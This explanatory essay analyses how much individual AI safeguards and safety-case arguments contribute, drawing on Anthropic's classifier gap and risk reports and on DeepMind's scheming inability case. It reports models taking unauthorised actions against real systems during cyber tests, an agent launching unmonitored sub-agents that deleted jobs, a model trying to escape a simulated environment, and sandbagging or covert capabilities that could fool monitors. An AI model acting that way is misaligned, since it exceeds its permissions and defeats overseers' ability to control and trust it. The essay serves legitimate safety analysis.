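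A developer could replace this wide range with a measurement by testing the classifiers on a model without refusal training. It would then have results for each layer alone and for both together. Anthropic already uses such models in other tests, including the trial with 24 people.

Other documents mainly describe the layers. In its post about Fable 5, Anthropic names classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring but gives no results for any of them. It also says it set the classifiers to block more borderline requests, including some harmless ones, than on earlier models, but it doesn't estimate how many extra attacks this stops.

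OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* also describes a full stack of safeguards. Deciding whether the monitoring OpenAI added for GPT-6 Astra is worth its computing power requires knowing how much harmful behaviour it catches that the other safeguards miss. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains how to build a safety case from safeguards but does not test the company's current models.

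According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* doesn't deal with cyber risk directly. Without a stated limit on the risk from cyber misuse, even a good set of results couldn't show that a layer is necessary to stay within that limit.

The Fable 5 post proposes a scale for the severity of jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A developer could test a model with and without a layer and use the scale to compare the severity of the jailbreaks that succeed.

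The scores can change even if the model doesn't. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before then, the jailbreak would have given attackers something no other tool could. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak scores zero, and a classifier that blocked it would prevent almost no additional harm.

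## What has been learned when a safeguard was missing in use?

From May 2025 to April 2026, a gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers amounted to an accidental ablation on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

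Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for, and that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them, for example as a red-teamer. Anthropic's 2024 plan described careful vetting as a "compensating control" for partners who need looser safeguards, but on the feedback platforms the classifiers were off and the vetting was weak.

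### What the review found

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on the platforms during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, leaving 62 others. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served either harmless or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

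Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. Most of the conversations were short, and the company expects serious help with a weapon to take weeks of repeated questions. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so an attacker could have spread dozens of questions over many short conversations. thezvi also doubts that an attacker always needs extended help, because a single answer might solve the one problem blocking a project.

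Anthropic argues that misuse can be hard to see in a single request. According to ai.rud.is, the company wants to keep data from customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days, partly because the steps of a bioweapons project may look harmful only when read together. A review that judged each transcript separately could have missed such a project.

An attacker working as a red-teamer would have been even harder to find, because red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions. If one of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had only an 8 percent chance of including it. The reader would then have had to tell it apart from genuine testing.

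Anthropic can use the red-teaming to check the review. It knows which exercises included requests for help with biological weapons, so it can count how many of those transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag. This would give a rough estimate of how often the review catches open attempts, but not disguised ones.

### What 50,000 people without an attacker can prove

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for cases in which nobody has observed an event. Suppose a fraction *p* of the people whom vendors might hire are attackers. The chance that *n* of them include no attacker is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is therefore the 95 percent upper bound on the share of attackers. For 50,000 people:

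3 ÷ 50,000 = 6 in 100,000

The question is how many people would attempt misuse, and exchanges by the same person are not independent. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 133 million exchanges as *n*, which would give a bound of about 2 in 100 million.

The bound of 6 in 100,000 also assumes that the review would have caught every attacker. If it catches each one with probability *d*, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*d* × *n*). The table shows how quickly the bound rises as *d* falls. The last column gives the largest number of attackers for which the review would have had at least a 5 percent chance of missing them all, if it catches or misses each one independently.

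| Chance of catching an attacker | Upper bound per 100,000 people | Attackers the review could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 90% | 6.7 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 |
| 10% | 60 | 28 |

Even the best of these bounds may be far above the true share of attackers. If one person in a million would try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, a group of 50,000 would contain no such person about 95 percent of the time. A service with 100 million users would still have 100 of them, compared with 6,000 at a rate of 6 in 100,000.

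The absence of harm therefore hardly helps to decide whether the classifiers are redundant. If they are redundant, we would expect no additional harm during the gap. If they are the only thing that stops attackers, and one person in a million is an attacker, there would still be at least a 95 percent chance of no additional harm. The eleven months should then raise the odds that the classifiers are redundant by a factor of at most 1.05.

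Contractors may also differ from ordinary users, so a low rate of attackers among them would not justify removing the classifiers for everyone else. The contractors had paid work to do, and an attacker who didn't know about the gap had no special reason to join them. Attempts at misuse do occur elsewhere. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped bad actors from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

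### How one setting disabled two safeguards

A software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of exchanges the classifiers would have flagged, so none of them reached the people or systems that review flagged exchanges. Blocking stops a dangerous answer, and logging lets staff find someone who keeps trying to get one. Anthropic's 2024 plan had counted real-time classifiers and after-the-fact monitoring as separate layers.

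A fault tree that listed blocking and review as independent events would have missed this. Suppose that blocking fails against a malicious group with probability 0.02 and review fails with probability 0.3. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.006. Now add a 1 percent chance that the group's traffic carries the flag:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.006 = 0.016

The risk is more than two and a half times as high. The flag is a common cause whose failure alone is enough to defeat both layers, which makes it a minimal cut set by itself. Anthropic could remove this common cause by giving blocking and logging separate settings.

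The flag also hid the gap it created, because an empty log looks the same whether nobody has asked for anything dangerous or the logging is off. The empty logs should have seemed odd on these platforms, since red-teamers were deliberately asking about weapons. A developer could send a known harmful request through every channel each day and raise an alarm if the classifier didn't block and record it, which would have exposed the flag within a day.

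In another incident that ai.rud.is describes, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff noticed the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists, whereas it had transcripts to review in the previous incident.

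After an outsider's tip in April 2026, Anthropic found another problem with the feedback platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data, but the incident shows that some people the vendors had vetted were willing to break the rules.

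### Why the rating changed

Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, in February 2026, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low". The gap was still open then, and the company now admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August it corrected the February rating to "low".

The correction does not clearly show how much the classifiers contribute. Anthropic judged the risk "very low" if they covered all the traffic and "low" if they didn't, so full coverage would be necessary for the better rating. But thezvi's summary of the August report still gives biological risk as low rather than "very low", although the gap had closed in April.

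One likely reason is that the discovery made Anthropic think it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere without its knowledge. The rating therefore combines the extra risk on one channel with doubt about whether safeguards are running on the others. Readers also can't turn the change into a number because, as thezvi points out, the labels have no strict definitions.

Outside checks on these judgements have been limited. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, can request an external review of the reports but had not done so. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator, covers a different part of the August report and is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the text.

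### When testers remove safeguards on purpose

Deliberately removing a safeguard can avoid some of these problems, because testers know which safeguard is off and can record what happens. But in the summer of 2026, such tests caused harm outside the laboratory.

On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were in cybersecurity evaluations, running without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their full abilities. An outside partner's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, which works out to about one incident per 47,000 runs. Casar's office also asked which models and types of test these runs covered, because the rate can't be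 applied to a particular test without that information.

AISI reported a separate case on August 4. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, again without the usual safeguards, and had deliberately given them internet access. In ten runs, the models took unsanctioned actions against real targets. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, counts 19 actions in total. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two.

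Anthropic acknowledged in August that in the July incidents it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. That configuration had become strictly necessary because the cyber safeguards were off, and it failed. In the AISI test, the researchers had opened the internet connection themselves, so more depended on how the models behaved. Anthropic wrote in a later investigation that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

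Removing a safeguard for a test can make the remaining safeguards more important before anyone has checked whether they are sufficient. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them with new rules. Testers must keep the environment offline by default and verify this before every evaluation. They must also state in each prompt what the model may and may not do, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds. These measures temporarily replace some of the protection that the test removes.

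The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

The tests provide little evidence of how much the cyber safeguards contribute. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8 percent of AISI's runs without the safeguards, but measuring their effect would require similar runs with them on. If 122 such runs had produced no incident, the rule of three would put the rate below about 2.5 percent, which would be a clear difference. Even then, the result would apply mainly to cyber evaluations, which Anthropic considers unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles. In the July incidents, the testers had also told Claude that it had no internet access, which may have led it to doubt that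 the systems it reached were real.

### Learning from a missing layer without waiting for harm

An outage can prove that a safeguard did not cover some of the traffic, or reveal that two safeguards depended on the same setting. It cannot show that a safeguard prevents harm unless harm occurs while the safeguard is missing. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one successful attack, a developer would have to leave the safeguard off long enough to expect three successful attacks. If one user in a million is an attacker, that would take three million users without a classifier, even if every attacker succeeded. No developer could justify such a test for biological weapons.

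Anthropic could still get a more useful measurement from the contractors' transcripts by running the missing classifiers over them and counting the exchanges they would have blocked in which the model gave dangerous help. Making this estimate would put nobody at further risk because the answers already exist. Sonnet 5's flags can't replace the count, because Sonnet 5 may flag different exchanges from the classifiers, and a flagged question doesn't show that the model answered it.

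Developers can also use simulation to study the effect of a missing safeguard. To learn what its checks on training tasks contribute, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks in which models had cheated or could have cheated. It then tested the model in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents, with another AI simulating every tool so that no action could reach a real system. The model tried to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training did not misbehave to that degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

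Unlike the summer's incidents, this experiment included a comparison. But it used a concentrated set of bad tasks. Anthropic's review of its normal training mix had flagged only a little over 10 percent of the tasks. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can make a model dangerous, but to measure how much the checks contribute, Anthropic would have to train one model on the normal mix with the flawed tasks left in and another with them removed.

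## Does each line of argument in a safety case carry weight of its own?

A reviewer can test whether a safety case needs a claim by deleting the claim and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument didn't need the claim. Otherwise, the remaining argument is not sufficient to conclude that the system is safe, although the system may still be safe.

### Deleting a claim

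Software engineers have automated this test for formal proofs. A program called a model checker can prove that a design, such as the control logic of an aircraft, always meets a safety requirement. In *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (2016), Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen showed how to find out which parts of the design such a proof uses. An inductive validity core is a set of assumptions that suffices for the proof, and it is minimal if the proof fails without any one of them. ("Inductive" refers to proof by mathematical induction, not to evidence from experience.)

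One requirement can have several minimal cores, which are sets of assumptions that are enough to prove it only if none is removed. An assumption in every core is necessary for the proof. An assumption in only some cores has a substitute, and one in none is irrelevant. Minimal path sets in a fault tree work the same way, with safeguards in place of assumptions.

Developers mostly write AI safety cases in prose, which makes deleting a claim a less reliable test of whether it is necessary. A reader may supply the deleted premise from common sense without noticing, and the author may have left other premises unstated, so they can't be deleted. Deleting a claim also leaves only an open question, so it does less damage than finding the claim false, which can discredit evidence elsewhere in the case.

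### Two legs and one shared premise

Google DeepMind published a case with an unusually clear structure in 2025. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues argue that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Their argument, as Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, comes down to three claims:

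- **Premise:** To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in.
- **Stealth leg:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth.
- **Awareness leg:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness.

The premise and either line of argument are enough to support the conclusion, so the case has two minimal cores. A reviewer can remove one line of argument and the conclusion is still supported, but it isn't supported without the premise.

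Phuong and colleagues support the legs with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Suppose each leg has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both legs are wrong 1 percent of the time. Now suppose that half of each leg's doubt comes from one assumption they share, for example that the model did its best on the tests. This assumption fails with probability 0.05. When it holds, each leg still fails for its own reasons with probability 0.0526, which keeps its total at 10 percent. Then:

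P(both wrong) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053

The second leg now cuts the doubt from 10 percent to 5.3 percent, not to 1 percent. A third leg that relies on the same assumption would lower it only to 5.01 percent, just as another safeguard adds little protection against a common cause of failure.

The shared assumption in this example is a real concern because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, Google DeepMind offers no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They also find the stealth tests less independent than one would expect from their number. Better models could weaken both legs at once, because developers want situational awareness, and some of the abilities behind stealth, to make models more useful. The reviewers think the case should specify what behaviour would make it invalid.

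The arguments also affect each other. If the safety case just omits the argument that the model lacks situational awareness, the argument that it lacks stealth ability is as strong as before. But if the model does have situational awareness, it may recognise that it is being tested, so its poor results on the stealth tests are weaker evidence that it lacks stealth ability.

### What a second leg adds

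Engineers used arguments with several legs long before AI developers did. When a nuclear plant relies on a computer-based safety system, for instance, British regulators ask for one leg about how well the developers built the system and another made up of independent checks on the result. In *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), Bloomfield and Littlewood treated confidence in a claim as a probability and compared diverse arguments with diverse versions of a program. A leg can mislead because its evidence is weak or an assumption behind it is false, so a second leg helps most if it has different assumptions.

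In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Littlewood and Wright worked through a simplified case with two lines of argument, or "legs", for a claim about how often a safety system would fail when needed. One leg was based on testing and the other on formal verification. In a plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third of its earlier level. With other inputs, adding a second leg that entirely supported the claim lowered confidence in it. They took no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

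A second favourable result can lower confidence if it is suspiciously good. Suppose the first leg leaves a developer 90 percent confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In the second leg, the model fails every task, including some easy ones. This would happen 20 percent of the time with a model that lacks the ability and 40 percent of the time with a model that has it, because many models with the ability would sandbag. The odds that the ability is absent fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, and confidence falls to 82 percent, even though both results seemed favourable.

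### Counterexamples to the premise

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's case. They looked for severe harm that needed no great stealth and chose two software failures:

- On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The losses exceeded $460 million.

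In both cases a single change got through ordinary controls. This matters because Google DeepMind supports the stealth half of the premise by comparing AI with employees. It argues that normal oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The safety case labels this support "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of analogy.

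CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose losses fall short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The reviewers counted harm as severe if one incident caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. They had to choose these figures themselves because the safety case doesn't define severe harm. Elsewhere Google DeepMind reserves the term for incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and perhaps neither failure meets that standard.

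Both failures show that ordinary oversight doesn't reliably stop damaging changes, which makes the required level of stealth look too high. But both were also accidents, so they don't show how often a deliberate attempt would succeed or whether it would require situational awareness.

The reviewers challenged the situational awareness half of the argument by checking its sources. Google DeepMind cites two works as evidence of an expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers read these works as supporting only the weaker view that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

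Google DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review's main text reports no answer from the company to the counterexamples. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the standards of a deployment decision, which is fair only if the company used it to make one.

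Google DeepMind could make the argument sturdier by splitting the premise. The stealth leg doesn't need the claim about awareness, and the awareness leg doesn't need the claim about stealth. The two minimal cores would then have nothing in common:

- Severe harm requires top human-level stealth, and the model lacks it.
- Severe harm requires basic situational awareness, and the model lacks it.

Suppose each of these four claims is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The published argument needs both halves of the premise and at least one leg, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.81 × 0.99 = 0.198. After the split, which uses the same evidence, each core fails with probability 0.19, and the argument fails only if both cores do, which has a probability of 0.19² = 0.036. If CrowdStrike refutes the stealth half, the published argument fails, but the split one still has the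 awareness core, which has a 19 percent chance of being wrong.

### Keeping doubts in the case

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, set out in 2021. Its goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers record each doubt as a *defeater* and attach it to the part of the argument it could undermine. The developer then has to refute the defeater, repair the case, or assess the remaining risk and get the decision-makers to accept it.

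Defeaters allow a stricter removal test, in which the reviewer assumes that a doubt is justified and checks which parts of the argument then fail. The CrowdStrike example contradicts the premise, so both published cores fail. The possibility of sandbagging doesn't contradict the premise, but it means the test results no longer support either leg. A doubt about one stealth test may make no difference if the other tests are enough.

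Google DeepMind itself listed several defeaters and judged that its case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable.

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the case does not justify deployment. One concerns the tests. Another concerns human oversight, where the comparison with employees is weak because AI systems can produce more work than people can check and many of them can make the same error at once. The third is that the developer relied only on evidence about the product, whereas aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about the developer's processes and organisation. A line of argument based on that evidence would add more than further testing, because it wouldn't depend on how the model behaves under test.

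Individual pieces of evidence can also be redundant. The reviewers asked whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model lacks some ability. Models without the ability fail a certain test 90 percent of the time, and models with it fail 30 percent of the time. If the model fails the test, the odds that it lacks the ability rise to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. If it also fails a second, independent test of the same quality, they rise to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But if the second test always gives the same result as the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1, and the developer could remove the second test without weakening the case.

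Barrett and colleagues reported no such numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the tests give moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show stealth or situational awareness on these tasks. They found only weak support for the claim the argument needs, that the model lacks these abilities in actual use. More tests of the same kind would mainly strengthen the narrow claim.

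### One claim beneath the others

Anthropic's safety cases about misalignment also rely in several places on the same premise, that the company's models lack strong covert capabilities, which would let them deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. This premise has become more prominent with each version of the argument.

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that would require long, reliable and undetected effort, but less about one-off actions. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the second claim rested on an alignment assessment, and the third claim, that the model could not undermine this assessment, supported the second.

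Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, has two "pillars". A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so a low enough probability of either would keep the risk low. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as often independent, but it uses tests of covert capabilities for both pillars. A model that could hide its goals from auditors might also hide its actions from monitors. The pillars are therefore like the two legs with a shared assumption, and multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk.

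The August 2026 *Risk Report* made the absence of strong covert capabilities Claim 1. The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal system. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2.

Anthropic adds up three risks: misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, the same through any other pathway, and misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. It then divides the risk from the listed pathways by kind of misalignment, which may be known, unknown and *pervasive* (present across a broad range of inputs), or unknown and *context-dependent* (present only in situations that tests may miss). For each kind:

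risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented

Within each kind of misalignment, a low value for one factor can offset a high value for another. Anthropic has already seen some misalignment, so the probability of the known kind is high, and the low risk estimate depends on the other two factors. The risks from each kind are added together, as are the three overall risks, so each needs its own argument because a low risk in one place doesn't cancel a high risk elsewhere.

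Covert capabilities don't appear in the formula, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic could delete Claim 1 without noticing a gap. But most of the estimates depend on Claim 1, and thezvi reports that Anthropic accepts that many other claims fail if it is false. The table lists the other seven claims from Anthropic's report and shows how each would be weakened if Claim 1 were false.

| Claim | Effect if models had strong covert capabilities |
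|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The known cases might be only those that models failed to hide |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The lack of warning signs would mean little |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The same, with fewer chances to notice a problem |
| 5. Harm from known and context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Monitors might miss every attempt |
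| 6. Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Monitors would face a model that had already passed every test |
| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | Little direct effect |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Tampering would be harder to detect |

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose one kind of misalignment occurs with probability 0.01 and 10 percent of its harm would go unprevented, so 0.001 of the possible harm remains. If Claim 1 is false, the figures are 0.05 and 80 percent, which leaves 0.04. With a 10 percent doubt about Claim 1, the expected share is:

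0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0049

This estimate is almost five times the one that assumes Claim 1 is true, and about 80 percent of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. Further evidence for the other claims would reduce it much more if that evidence still counted when Claim 1 was false.

Claim 3 is itself a multi-legged argument. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and, separately, "unlikely" given its alignment assessment. It considers such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" given each of two further legs, its experiments with adversarially designed training and the covered models' own training. Together, the four legs are supposed to make it "very unlikely". That step requires the legs to be at least partly independent, but the first two both depend on the assumption that a misaligned model would show signs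 of misalignment.

In experiments, Anthropic deliberately trained misaligned models, but their misbehaviour wasn't subtle, and the company thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything comparable. It has become less confident about this since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

Part of Claim 5 is Anthropic's argument that a model would probably need several attempts to cause harm, that many of these would happen where monitors are running, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitors have an independent 30 percent chance of catching each attempt, they have a 97 percent chance of catching at least one of ten. The argument is much weaker for one-off actions, such as the single bad update that caused the CrowdStrike outage, because monitors would have only a 30 percent chance of catching them. The 2025 pilot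 report had also treated one-off actions as less certain.

### When a model hides nothing

Even if Claim 1 is true, the other claims may still fail, because someone has to look for the signs a model leaves. thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. Anthropic found the three intrusions it disclosed in July only through a retrospective review begun after the events at OpenAI.

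AISI's cyber tests raise a similar doubt. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published the August report, so Claim 2 did not account for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later counted unsanctioned actions in nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. Researchers could read about these actions in the transcripts, so the incident doesn't contradict Claim 1. But the audits before release had shown no sign of such behavior, which weakens the alignment assessment as support for Claim 3.

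The evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests in which models were poor at reasoning and acting without leaving traces. thezvi objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those tests, although other evidence offers some reassurance. Anthropic puts the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first in its list of limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can expose weak reasoning. According to thezvi, Claude did question whether training might have contaminated the alignment assessment. But the review can't independently support Claim 1, because a model able to mislead its testers could also mislead the readers of its review.

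Claims 7 and 8 depend less on Claim 1, but the conclusion needs both. thezvi notes that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so the total can't be "very low" no matter how strong the other claims are. For Claim 7, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause catastrophe and that its eight pathways cover the possibilities it found. thezvi rejects this claim. If Anthropic designed its defences with these eight pathways in mind, success against them is weak evidence that the defences would work against a pathway nobody considered. The eight pathways would provide better evidence if they were a "held out test set", meaning examples the designers had not seen.

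### Outside reviews of Anthropic's arguments

The independent evaluator METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its conclusion to also cover future models within a stated scope. The argument therefore also needs the claim that the new model is similar enough to the old one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met its conditions for coverage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

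METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and in a review of the March version. Both times, it found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote a relatively lightweight review of the misalignment section of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

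METR's reviews of a neighbouring topic, the risk that AI automates research and development, show most clearly why a conclusion and its support should be judged separately. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from such automation by Opus 4.6 or a less capable model was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low, but a reader who accepted the report's evidence would not have sufficient reason to believe that it was.

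METR reviewed the August report with access to a private version and extensive other non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's judgement of low risk therefore did not depend on the claim that the models were still below the threshold. That claim may still be necessary for a different conclusion, such as which precautions Anthropic's policy requires.
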